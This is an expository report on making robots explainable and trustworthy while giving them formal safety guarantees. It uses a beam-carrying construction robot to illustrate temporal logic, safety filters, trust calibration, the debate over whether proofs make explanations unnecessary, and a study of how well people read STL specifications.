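# Explainable and trustworthy robot behaviour alongside formal safety guarantees

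## What do a robot's intelligence, explainability and trustworthiness mean?

Explainable and trustworthy robotics is the study of how to build robots whose behaviour people can understand, question and rely on to the right degree. Formal safety guarantees come from formal methods, a separate field in which computer scientists and control engineers prove mathematically that a model of a machine and its surroundings meets a precise requirement. Both fields apply to robots that work close to people. Even if a proof shows that a robot will never break a safety rule under listed assumptions, the people beside it may be unable to tell why it stopped, what it will do next or whether the rule is sensible.

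For decades robots raised few such questions, because they did the same thing every time. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort robots into three generations. Machines of the 1950s to 1970s replayed fixed motions without sensing anything. From the 1970s to the 2000s robots gained cameras and force and touch sensors but still followed if-then rules. Since the 2010s robots have planned, learned from experience and handled situations outside their original programming. The dates are rough, since Shakey, a research robot of the late 1960s, already planned its routes. In this report, a robot behaves intelligently if it chooses its actions by planning or learning rather than following a fixed script, whether or not it is conscious.

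### A robot that carries steel beams

A wheeled robot might carry steel beams from a building site's unloading bay to the foot of a crane, halting when a worker comes within three metres.

The robot's state is the set of facts that affect what happens next, such as its position and speed, whether it is carrying a beam, and how far away the nearest worker is. Its controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, maps what the robot senses or estimates about its state to its next action. A scripted controller would drive the robot along the same line every day and stop it on a signal. An intelligent one might plan a new route around a fresh trench, or might have learned over many simulated runs to slow down before blind corners. When the robot halts, the cause could be a planner, a learned behaviour or a separate safety component that overrides both. The halt looks the same to a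 worker nearby in all three cases, which is a large part of why explanations are hard to get right.

Engineers often model such a machine as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition: a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. For example, if the worker is four metres away and the robot keeps driving, the model might give a probability of 0.7 that the worker is three metres away at the next step, 0.2 that the distance is still four metres, and 0.1 that it is two. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so if a worker who has just waved is more likely to step forward, the state has to include the wave. Once the controller has fixed an action for every state,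 what happens next depends only on chance, and a computer can calculate the probability that the robot ever reaches a state it should avoid.

### Rules about "never" and "eventually"

A specification is a precise statement of what the robot must always do or never do, and most specifications mix two kinds of property. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as the moving robot touching a worker. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as the beam reaching the crane. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an aircraft's control system, which must never be in take-off and landing mode at once (safety) and must eventually reach cruising altitude (liveness).

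Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a beam robot that never leaves its charging point satisfies every "never" on the list. Kress-Gazit and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car joining a motorway. The safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is close, but that is impractical on a busy road. A recording can show when a safety violation happened, but no finite recording can refute a bare "eventually", because the beam might still arrive later. Engineers therefore usually add a deadline.

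Temporal logic is a notation for rules of this sort. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, introduce its most common form in robotics, linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats time as a sequence of steps. An LTL formula starts from statements that are simply true or false at each step, such as "a worker is near", and joins them with "and", "not", "if … then" and four operators for time: $G$ (always), $F$ (eventually), $X$ (at the next step) and $U$ (until). The halting rule of the beam robot becomes

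$$G(\mathit{near} \Rightarrow X\,\mathit{still})$$

In words, this rule is "Always, if a worker is near, then at the next step the robot stands still." The delivery rule, $G(\mathit{loaded} \Rightarrow F\,\mathit{delivered})$, means "Always, if the robot has a beam on board, then eventually the beam is delivered." It has the request-and-response form, which Tumova and colleagues list among the common patterns.

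If a worker stays next to the loaded robot forever, no controller can satisfy both rules. Engineers deal with this by adding an assumption about the surroundings to the requirement, such as that the area around the robot clears again and again, and requiring good behaviour only while the assumption holds. LTL formulas are also easy to misread. In LTL, "the robot stands still until the path is clear" is true only if the path eventually becomes clear, but the English sentence doesn't specify whether it does.

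Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false statements with measured quantities and adds time windows. The formula $G_{[0,600]}(d \geq 1)$ means that the distance $d$ between the beam and the nearest worker stays at or above one metre for the next 600 seconds. STL also allows a score, called robustness, which for this formula is the smallest value of $d - 1$ over the ten minutes. A closest approach of 1.4 metres gives +0.4, and one of 0.8 metres gives −0.2. A worker can lower the score by walking up to a stationary robot. As Tumova and colleagues point out, whether the robot keeps a safe distance from a human depends on both of them.

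### Four words for understanding a machine

Researchers often use transparency, interpretability, explainability and faithfulness without clearly distinguishing them, and the definitions they do give conflict. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft standard for autonomous systems, defines explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025), explainability covers the what, the how and the why of a robot's behaviour, while transparency mostly covers the what and the how and leaves the observer to infer the why. The glossary of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines a transparent model as one whose internal logic people can fully see and understand, which is close to what other authors mean by interpretability. Using each term consistently matters more than deciding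 which definition is right, and the example of the halt on the building site is enough to establish a consistent usage.

Transparency means that information is available. The beam robot is transparent if somebody can obtain its sensor readings, the rules in force and the action it chose. A million-line log may meet this definition and still be useless to a bricklayer. Winfield and colleagues also require the information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour and presented in a form that is meaningful to the people receiving it.

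Interpretability means a person can understand the mechanism directly, as with a controller made of ten if-then rules. A neural network with millions of numerical weights is not interpretable, even if its maker publishes them all.

Explainability means that the system answers questions about its behaviour. The simplest is "why did you do that?" A contrastive question includes an alternative ("why did you stop and not go round?"). A counterfactual question is about what the robot would do if the facts were different, such as Winfield and colleagues' example for a care robot, "what would you do if I fell down?" They want robots to answer such questions because the answers let the user build a mental model of how the robot will behave in new situations.

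A faithful explanation states what actually determined the robot's action. Suppose a robot halts, and when the foreman asks why, its display reads "worker within three metres". A worker is indeed there, but the robot halted because its safety component treats dust on the laser scanner as an obstacle. The message is true and plausible but unfaithful. When the foreman sends the worker away, the robot still does not move.

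*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* notes that explanations of opaque systems often come from a separate, simpler model that imitates most of the original's behaviour. Where the two behave differently, the explanation describes the simpler model rather than the original. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, also warn that the explanations language models produce for robots can be convincing without reflecting the system's internal reasoning.

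### Trust and trustworthiness

Much of the field still uses the definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (2004), where Lee and See describe it as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. A person can have one without the other. An operator may trust a machine but leave it switched off because starting it takes too long, and a labourer may distrust the beam robot but walk past it because the foreman is in a hurry. Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of facts about the system itself, such as its competence and reliability, according to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026).

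Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the robot can do, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. In their examples from older automation, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship went off course and finally ran aground, and some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. On the building site, a worker who ducks under a moving beam because the robot "always stops" overtrusts it. A crew that fences the robot off and carries the beams by hand may be undertrusting it, depending on how good the robot is.

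Calibrated trust is the state between these errors, in which a person's reliance on the robot rises and falls with how reliable it is in the case at hand. More trust is therefore not the aim, and *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) treats calibration as separate from the amount of trust. If the scanner works well in dry weather and poorly in heavy rain, a worker who relies on the robot equally in both has badly calibrated trust, even if the worker's average opinion of it is accurate. This definition mixes an attitude (trust) with a behaviour (reliance). It follows existing practice in doing so, since *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow a machine's advice.

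The same paper reports a stricter condition from the literature, under which trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. A worker who relies on the beam robot because of its friendly yellow paint does not meet this condition, even if the robot is trustworthy, because the worker would have relied just as readily on a dangerous robot in the same paint.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) holds that a perfectly safe system which nobody understands produces only blind acceptance or blanket rejection, which would mean that calibrated trust requires understanding. This seems too strong. Lee and See describe trust as what guides people when a complete understanding of the machine is impractical, and a crew that has watched the robot halt correctly for six months has some grounds for relying on it. Those grounds are weakest in a situation the crew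 has never seen. An explanation might provide grounds for trust there that a track record cannot, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

### A framework from October 2026

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle et al., 2026) proposes a way to combine physical safety with human understanding. It defines trustworthiness as the extent to which a robot's body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance by both direct users and bystanders, and it calls for evidence on three dimensions before anyone claims that a robot is trustworthy.

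They define safety as keeping physical risk within limits set for the task and the person, before, during and after contact. For contact forces, they use the margin $\rho = 1 - F/F_{\max}$, where $F$ is the force on the person and $F_{\max}$ is the most that the context allows. If the limit were 150 newtons, a push of 120 would leave a margin of 0.2 and a push of 180 would give −0.2. The formula covers blunt impact and sustained contact, but clamping, such as a beam pinning someone against a wall, needs other criteria.

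Behavioural intelligibility has two parts, predictability and legibility. Predictability is how well the robot's motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The framework scores it as the average log-probability per step that a model of human expectations assigns to the path. Legibility is how early the motion reveals the goal to someone who does not know it. Suppose the beam robot has two drop-off points, one on each side of the crane. If it drives straight down the middle before turning, an onlooker may still give each point a probability of 0.5 when the robot is halfway along. If it veers left at the start, the onlooker's probability for the left point might reach 0.9 at once, but a worker who already knew the destination will find the path odd. Exaggerated motion can therefore make the robot more legible but less predictable.

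Perceptual alignment means that people's beliefs about the robot's abilities and role are accurate. Researchers can test this by asking users to estimate, for example, how far the robot can sense, and comparing their answers with measured values. Overestimates and underestimates should be kept separate because they lead to different harms. Pagliarani and colleagues want reliance measured in the same sessions, since what people say about a robot often differs from what they do around it. In their worked example, a humanoid with soft arms hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. Safety covers pinching and spills, intelligibility covers where and when the cup will arrive, and alignment compares the contact forces the patient expects with those the robot exerts.

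The paper proposes the framework along with a research agenda, and argues that all three dimensions are necessary but does not test this claim. The framework is also mostly about anticipation, so a robot could score well on every measure and still be unable to explain, the day after an accident, why it moved. The paper treats accountability as a complement to the framework, and many of the reasons for wanting explanations concern accountability.

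### Who asks for an explanation

Winfield and colleagues assume that no single level of transparency suits everyone. The draft standard they describe, since adopted as IEEE 7001-2021, lists users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Engineers appear mainly as the people who must apply the standard, but they also need explanations, and more detailed ones than anyone on the site.

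When the beam robot halts, the operator (anyone who directs, supervises or works beside it) wants to know what it is doing and how to get the beam moving again. A bystander at the fence needs to know only that it is a machine, that it may be recording, and which way it is about to go. The engineer wants to know which component issued the stop command. If somebody is hurt, an accident investigator needs to know the events that led to the injury and, ideally, the robot's internal decisions behind them. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes driverless cars whose simple data recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

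Before the beam robot may work on the site, the inspector asks two questions, which Winfield and colleagues phrase as "is this system right?" (verification) and "is this the right system?" (validation). To verify the robot, the inspector checks whether it halts whenever a worker comes within three metres. To validate it, the inspector considers whether three metres is a sensible distance for a machine carrying a six-metre beam.

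## What does a safety proof establish, and why might an operator still need an explanation?

Engineers can obtain a formal safety guarantee by searching every state of a model (model checking), constructing the controller from a specification (synthesis), or correcting the controller's actions while the robot runs (a safety filter). The guarantee depends on a model, a specification and assumptions that engineers write, and a muddy building site may not match any of them. What an explanation can add depends largely on these mismatches.

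### Model checking

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. Suppose an engineer describes the beam robot by its distance from the nearest worker in whole metres from 0 to 10, its speed (0, 1 or 2 metres per second) and whether it has a beam on board. That gives 11 × 3 × 2 = 66 states. The program starts from the initial state, adds every state that the next move of the robot or the worker could produce, and repeats this until no new states appear. If no state breaks the rule, the rule holds for every run of the model, however long. If one does, the program returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of moves that leads to that state. For an "eventually" rule, the program looks for a loop that the robot could follow forever without delivering the beam. For an MDP, the result is a probability instead of a yes or no.

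Model checking covers every possible run, though only in the model, whereas a thousand test drives cover just a thousand runs. The main obstacle is the number of states, which grows from 66 to about 156 billion if the engineer tracks the distances of ten workers separately. Some tools avoid listing states one by one, but engineers usually also have to simplify the model, and each simplification can introduce another difference between the model and the site.

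### Synthesis

A model checker needs a finished design to check, and synthesis produces one. Tumova and colleagues describe the standard synthesis method for LTL, which draws heavily on model checking.

A robot might have to deliver beams again and again and never enter a trench. A program first translates the formula for this requirement into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads the robot's history step by step and accepts it if the machine passes through an accepting state infinitely often. This automaton enters its accepting state at each delivery and has no valid move once the robot is in the trench. The program then combines the automaton with a map of the robot's possible moves, so each point in the combined graph records where the robot is and how far it has got with the requirement. Next, the program searches this graph for a path that leads into a loop containing an accepting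 state, and the actions along that path become the robot's plan. For example, the robot might go from the charger to the unloading bay and then back and forth between the bay and the crane forever. If there is no such path, no plan on that map can satisfy the specification.

Workers complicate the search because the robot doesn't choose their moves. The program treats the problem as a game against the workers and looks for a strategy that wins whatever they do. Engineers often state the task as $\varphi_e \Rightarrow \varphi_g$, where $\varphi_e$ lists the assumptions about the surroundings and $\varphi_g$ the goals. This formula is true whenever $\varphi_e$ is false. Suppose $\varphi_e$ is the earlier assumption that the area around the robot keeps clearing. If the area never clears, a robot that does nothing satisfies the specification, and a robot that stops the area from clearing by parking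 across the workers' only way out satisfies it too. Engineers have to rule out such solutions separately.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues rank the techniques by how exhaustive they are. Synthesis ranks first, but it needs the most computation and the coarsest model. Verification of a finished design comes next, followed by runtime monitoring, in which a program checks the robot against its specification while it works. Testing ranks last because it gives no formal guarantee, although it can handle the most realistic systems. They conclude that engineers need a combination of these techniques.

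### The safety filter

Neither method is easy to apply to a controller that is a large neural network. A safety filter leaves such a controller unchanged, but checks each proposed action and changes it when safety would otherwise be lost. A shield is a kind of filter that blocks actions whose risk is too high. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics for a filter that assists drivers in a racing simulator, and the same equations apply to a robot on a building site.

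Let $x$ be the robot's state and $u$ its action, and let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows. The engineer chooses a safety margin $g(x)$ that is negative exactly in the states that count as failures. These states form the failure set:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{x : g(x) < 0\}$$

It isn't enough for the robot to be outside the failure set now. A robot travelling at full speed ten centimetres from the limit has not failed yet, but no brake can save it. The filter therefore needs a function that takes the future into account, the safety value function:

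$$V(x) = \min\{\,g(x),\ \max_{u} V(f(x,u))\,\}$$

$V(x)$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it starts from $x$ and always takes the best available action. The maximum picks the action that leads to the best next state. The minimum is needed because a large margin later cannot make up for a failure now. Because $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, a computer solves it by starting with $V = g$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. The robot can stay out of the failure set forever exactly when it starts from a state with $V(x) \geq 0$.

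The simplest filter, which Oh and colleagues call a last-resort filter, passes the controller's action through while $V(x) > 0$ and overrides it with the safest available action once $V(x)$ has fallen to 0. This works because, by the equation, $V(x)$ is never larger than $\max_u V(f(x,u))$, so if $V(x) = 0$, at least one action leads to a state whose value is 0 or more. The filter takes that action, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

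Such an override is abrupt, since the filter does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function allows earlier and gentler corrections. This is a function $h(x)$ that is never negative within a chosen set of safe states, together with a condition on each step from $x$ to the next state $x'$:

$$h(x') - h(x) \geq -\alpha h(x), \qquad 0 < \alpha \leq 1$$

Moving $h(x)$ to the right-hand side gives $h(x') \geq (1-\alpha)h(x)$, so the robot may use up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its remaining margin in one step. If $h$ is not negative now, it will not be negative at the next step. Among the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's proposal. The hard part is finding a function $h$ for which at least one such action always exists. Tumova and colleagues call this an open problem for robots whose motors and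 brakes have limits. The value function $V$ qualifies if it is smooth enough, but many barrier functions protect only a smaller set of states.

### Braking for a worker

Suppose the beam robot is driving straight towards a worker who is standing still, and the rule is that the distance $d$ from the front end of the beam to the worker must never fall below one metre. The margin is then $g = d - 1$. Once per second the controller sets an acceleration of between −1 and +1 metres per second squared. From speed $v$, full braking takes $v^2/2$ metres, so the smallest margin under the best possible actions is

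$$V(d,v) = d - 1 - \tfrac{v^2}{2}$$

When the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and the worker is 5 metres away, $g = 4$ and $V = 5 - 1 - 2 = 2$. The general equation gives the same value. After one second of full braking, the robot has travelled 1.5 metres and is 3.5 metres from the worker, moving at 1 metre per second. At that point $V = 3.5 - 1 - 0.5 = 2$, and the smaller of 4 and 2 is 2.

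If the controller proposes each second not to slow down, the last-resort filter accepts at first because $V$ is positive. One second later the worker is 3 metres away and $V = 0$, so the filter applies full braking, and the robot stops two seconds later, exactly one metre from the worker.

The barrier filter uses $h = V$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so the margin may fall from 2 to no less than 1 in the first second. An acceleration $a$ gives a speed of $2 + a$ and a distance of $3 - a/2$, so $h(x') = -2.5a - a^2/2$. This is at least 1 for any $a$ between −1 and about −0.44. The controller proposed 0, so the filter changes this to −0.44. Repeating the calculation each second gives the right-hand columns below.

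| Time (s) | Last-resort: speed (m/s) | Last-resort: distance (m) | Barrier: speed (m/s) | Barrier: distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.56 | 3.22 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.96 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.13 |

The starting distance of 5 metres makes the last-resort filter look better than it is, because $V$ happens to be exactly 0 at a check. If the worker had been 4.5 metres away, $V$ would have been 1.5 at the first check and −0.5 at the second, and full braking would have ended half a metre from the worker. A filter that acts in steps has to either check very often or calculate the value of the next state before it accepts an action. The barrier condition avoids this mistake because it already refers to the next state.

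This robot's state consists of two numbers. Each additional number multiplies the work of computing $V$ on a grid, so for complicated machines Oh and colleagues and others approximate $V$ with a neural network. Because the approximation is not a proof, a guarantee needs an additional check while the machine runs. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid computing $V$ by choosing one backup manoeuvre in advance. Their filter predicts from the current state whether that manoeuvre would keep the aircraft within its limits and end somewhere safe. As the predicted margin shrinks, the filter mixes more of the manoeuvre into the pilot's command. In September 2024 they tested it on a modified F-16 fighter jet with a pilot who was deliberately trying to break the limits. The jet completed all fourteen tests, and the filter kept it out of the forbidden airspace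 and within its altitude limits.

### What the proof takes for granted

The braking proof is arithmetic, so it stays correct whatever happens on the site. Whether it protects the worker depends on the model, sensing, timing, operating conditions and specification. In the first four cases below, the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and the worker is 3 metres away when the last-resort filter begins to brake, which should be the right moment.

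The model includes a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared. If the robot brakes at only 0.7 in wet mud, it needs 2.86 metres to stop and ends up 14 centimetres from the worker. Singletary and colleagues met a mild version of this problem. They had set a limit of 4 g on the force the pilot would feel, and their filter never commanded more than that, but the measured force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. They had modelled the response of the aircraft's controls as a simple lag, and the real response was more complicated. They suggest adding a safety margin or using a better model of the controls.

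The proof also assumes that $d$ is the true distance. If dust or a bad reflection makes the scanner report 3.5 metres when the worker is 3 metres away, the robot brakes half a metre too late and stops half a metre from the worker. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that a robot's sensors differ in their noise and delay, so the robot has to estimate its state from imperfect evidence. Engineers can include random sensor noise in the model, but Tumova and colleagues explain that the guarantee then has to be a probability.

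Timing matters because the site keeps changing while the robot computes. If the robot starts braking 0.3 seconds after the measurement, it travels another 0.6 metres and stops 40 centimetres from the worker.

Operating conditions are the circumstances in which the engineer promises that the robot will be safe. Oh and colleagues compare them to a social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers. In the braking example, one condition is that the worker stands still. If the worker walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the two together cover 4 metres in the two seconds of braking, but there are only 3 metres between them. The engineer could prepare for the worst thing a worker might do, but the robot would then halt whenever anyone came near. Kress-Gazit and colleagues add that people become less careful around a machine as they get used to it, cutting corners and leaving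 less room. A robot's good safety record may therefore help make an assumption that was true in the first week false by the third month.

The specification can be the wrong rule. In the example, $d$ is the distance straight ahead of the beam. When the robot turns on the spot, both ends of a six-metre beam swing sideways, and the rear end can hit a worker while $d$ is still large, so the robot can injure somebody without breaking the specification. Kress-Gazit and colleagues regard some gap of this kind as unavoidable, because no specification covers everything a physical machine does.

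### What an explanation adds

Rerunning the proof would not reveal these failures, so somebody has to notice them on the site, where the proof itself is little help. In the position paper *The Trust-Safety Divide*, Salehi Fathabadi observes that a railway operator doesn't understand temporal logic formulas and that an inspector struggles with theorem prover output. Even engineers misread specifications. A plain statement of the rule behind a particular halt, such as "object less than one metre ahead of the beam", is easier to check. A rigger who has seen beams swing may immediately ask what the robot does about objects to the side. A proof can't prompt this question because it takes the rule as given.

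An explanation can also reveal a broken assumption, if it includes the figures the filter used. A driver standing in mud who reads "stopping distance 2.0 metres" has good reason to doubt that figure. However, a runtime monitor could compare measured braking with the assumed value and slow the robot faster than any driver could react. Explanations are therefore most useful for assumptions that nobody thought to monitor. People on the site know many things the robot cannot sense, for example that a school party is visiting that afternoon.

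A more ordinary use of an explanation is to get a halted robot moving again. At the end of the braking example, $V = 0$ for as long as the worker stays there, so the robot is safe but can't move. The foreman needs to know which condition is stopping the robot and what would clear it. A proof that the robot never comes too close doesn't include either. If the crew can't find out, they may start to bypass the filter. Salehi Fathabadi gives a hypothetical but plausible example in which train operators distrust a verified control system because they can't see why it makes its decisions. They override it by hand, which makes the railway less safe and less efficient.

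People may also want to contest a decision. Suppose the robot halts forty times in a shift, and the contractor blames the bricklayers for walking too close and docks their pay. The bricklayers need to know the cause of each halt, since dust may have caused some of them. Buijsman (2026) notes in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that some objections concern the facts a system used and others its reasoning. Access to the data may be enough for an objection about facts. But if the bricklayers accept every measurement and think the robot should not treat a person behind a barrier as a hazard, they need to know how it reached its decision.

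An operator may also need to know what the robot is for. In the conference talk *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, Fisher (2019) divides trustworthiness into reliability, meaning that the robot works dependably and predictably, and beneficiality, meaning that it is trying to help people and not harm them. If the beam robot takes a long detour past the site office on every trip, the reason might be a blocked path, or a goal that somebody added of photographing workers who arrive late. The robot could keep its distance perfectly in both cases, so a proof of the one-metre rule would not show which reason was the real one.

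Fisher proposes separating the robot's high-level decisions from its motor control and giving those decisions to what he calls a rational agent, a program that explicitly stores its beliefs, its goals and a reason for each choice. A model checker can then examine every possible execution of the program and verify, for instance, that it never chooses a route for any purpose except delivery. The stored reasons can also serve as explanations. This is an attractive way to combine proof and explanation, but it requires explicit goals, which a single neural network that turns camera images into wheel commands does not have.

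### The case for relying on the proof

Several philosophers deny that people need explanations from a machine that is reliable enough. Most of them write about medicine or science, and a robot with a proved safety filter arguably suits their argument better than the systems they usually discuss.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that where doctors don't understand the underlying causes of a disease, it is wrong to put explainability ahead of accuracy, because lower accuracy leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Medicine has often worked without explanations. Doctors rightly prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, similarly argues that people can have rational grounds for trusting scientists who classify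 images, even though those scientists can't fully explain their own thinking and irrelevant features may influence them without their knowledge.

Computational reliabilism turns this into a general theory. Durán and Jongsma, whom Buijsman quotes, hold that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can see inside the system. A high test score is not enough to show reliability. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail the standard however well it did in tests, because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to crime. Durán's indicators of reliability include expert competence, established research practice and formal methods, which are especially relevant to robots. Under this theory, a proof that $V$ never becomes negative, together with measured braking distances and a maintenance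 log, counts as evidence of reliability.

Explanations also have drawbacks. In the braking example, the worker has about two seconds, too little time to read anything. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, report the criticism that the imitation models used to explain opaque systems only rationalise a decision after the fact. A bricklayer who hears a plausible but false reason for a halt may be worse off than one who hears nothing and relies on the proof. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* adds that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead.

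Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, is only partly on this side of the debate, though people sometimes place him there. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A parent asks a child why she hit her brother, but doesn't insist on a reason when she starts to dance. Robbins would therefore let opaque systems make harmless decisions. One of his examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and detects 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators. He thinks a decision that could harm someone does need an explanation, and he would not leave it to machine learning at all. This is because he thinks an explanation is useful only if people already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and if they know that, they can program those considerations in directly.

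A beam robot could follow this advice. A learned controller would choose the route, which matters little as long as the robot is safe, and a hand-written filter would decide when to brake, using a rule that anybody can look up. This division no longer works if the filter is itself a neural network. The dilemma is also less convincing for a robot than for a loan application, because an engineer may know that the robot must avoid people but be unable to write down how to recognise a person in a camera image.

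### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether the machine alone has to be reliable, or the machine and its users together. Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but replies that a machine's accuracy doesn't determine the outcome when people work with it. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those helped by a system that was right 86% of the time scored 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% of a group without it, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with the system. In another study, professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort with the better system.

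These results apply only partly to robots, because the participants were deciding whether to take advice, whereas a safety filter brakes without human approval. But a crew still decides whether to switch the robot on, fence it off, bypass the filter or walk close to the beam, and the proof covers none of these choices. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate in medicine, finds a strong case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against unexplainable medical AI in general. Robots often act autonomously, so this somewhat supports providing explanations.

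Explanations might not improve matters. Buijsman admits that common explanation tools have made little difference in experiments, although in a few studies, explanations that helped people check a particular task reduced overreliance. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results overall, including mistakes and misuse, there is no outcome-based reason to replace it with a less accurate system that can be explained. The two sides could settle this point with evidence. A contractor could run the same verified robot with explanations on some sites and without them on others, and compare injuries, overrides and hours lost.

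Such a trial would not settle other parts of the dispute. Buijsman distinguishes being justified in believing a system's output from being justified in using the system. A proof may give excellent grounds for believing that the robot will stay a metre away under the stated conditions, but it is a moral question whether a contractor may run the robot among people who cannot question it. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Someone who accepts such a duty could agree that the robot should brake first and explain later, but still hold that the contractor owes the bricklayers a reason for the forty halts, even if the trial found that explanations prevented no injuries.

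## Can people tell from a formal specification what a robot will do?

Experiments give little support to the view that a controller described in temporal logic is interpretable. Many researchers hold this view because every symbol in a temporal logic formula has a defined meaning, whereas nobody can say what a single weight in a large neural network stands for. On this view, a specification might itself serve as an explanation.

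### A meaning for every symbol

A logic has formal semantics if its rules settle, for any formula and any run of the robot, whether the run satisfies the formula. That is a fact about the notation. A person understands a formula if they can work out which runs it allows, and a notation can have perfect semantics while its readers understand very little. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, quote this example from the literature and call it a simple case:

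$$(\varphi_1 \land \varphi_2) \lor (\neg\varphi_1 \land \varphi_3)$$

Here $\varphi_1$ is $G_{[470,491]}(z < 1.69)$, $\varphi_2$ is $G_{[473,490]}(v_y \geq 3.31)$ and $\varphi_3$ is $F_{[473,491]}(y < 10.54)$. In words, if $z$ stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then $v_y$ must be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise, $y$ must drop below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. Each part has a meaning, but the movement that the whole formula describes is hard to picture.

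Even someone who understands a robot's specification perfectly can learn from it what the robot will never do, but usually not what it will do next. The specification only defines which behaviours are allowed. The beam robot's rules, for example, may permit thousands of routes to the crane, and its controller picks one of them.

Siu and colleagues also checked the evidence for the claim. They searched Web of Science for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, but none of the three built that research into its method. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors. A single database search will miss some papers, but such tests were evidently rare.

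### Capture the flag with 62 people

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults, some of them volunteers from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. The participants learned a version of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. After practice questions with feedback, each judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60.

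Each case consisted of a map and an STL specification that limited the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins (the specification is "valid"), some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it. An inspector on the building site faces much the same question. Suppose the beam robot must reach the crane within ten minutes and never enter the trench. The inspector can easily picture a robot that obeys both rules by driving up the haul road, but must also think of one that obeys them by driving through the canteen.

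Participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33%. With 62 participants, the difference is too large to be due to chance, so people did understand something from the specifications. But half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

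Participants tended to judge specifications valid. They were right significantly more often than wrong when a specification was valid, and wrong significantly more often than right when it allowed the blue team to lose. The second effect was larger. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, although the question was about all the plans. In a safety inspection, this error is worse than the opposite one because it means approving rules that permit accidents.

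Participants' self-rated familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with their scores (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 people who rated themselves as familiar. Those 13 were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be of practical use. Choosing the most confident person to approve a specification would therefore have helped little.

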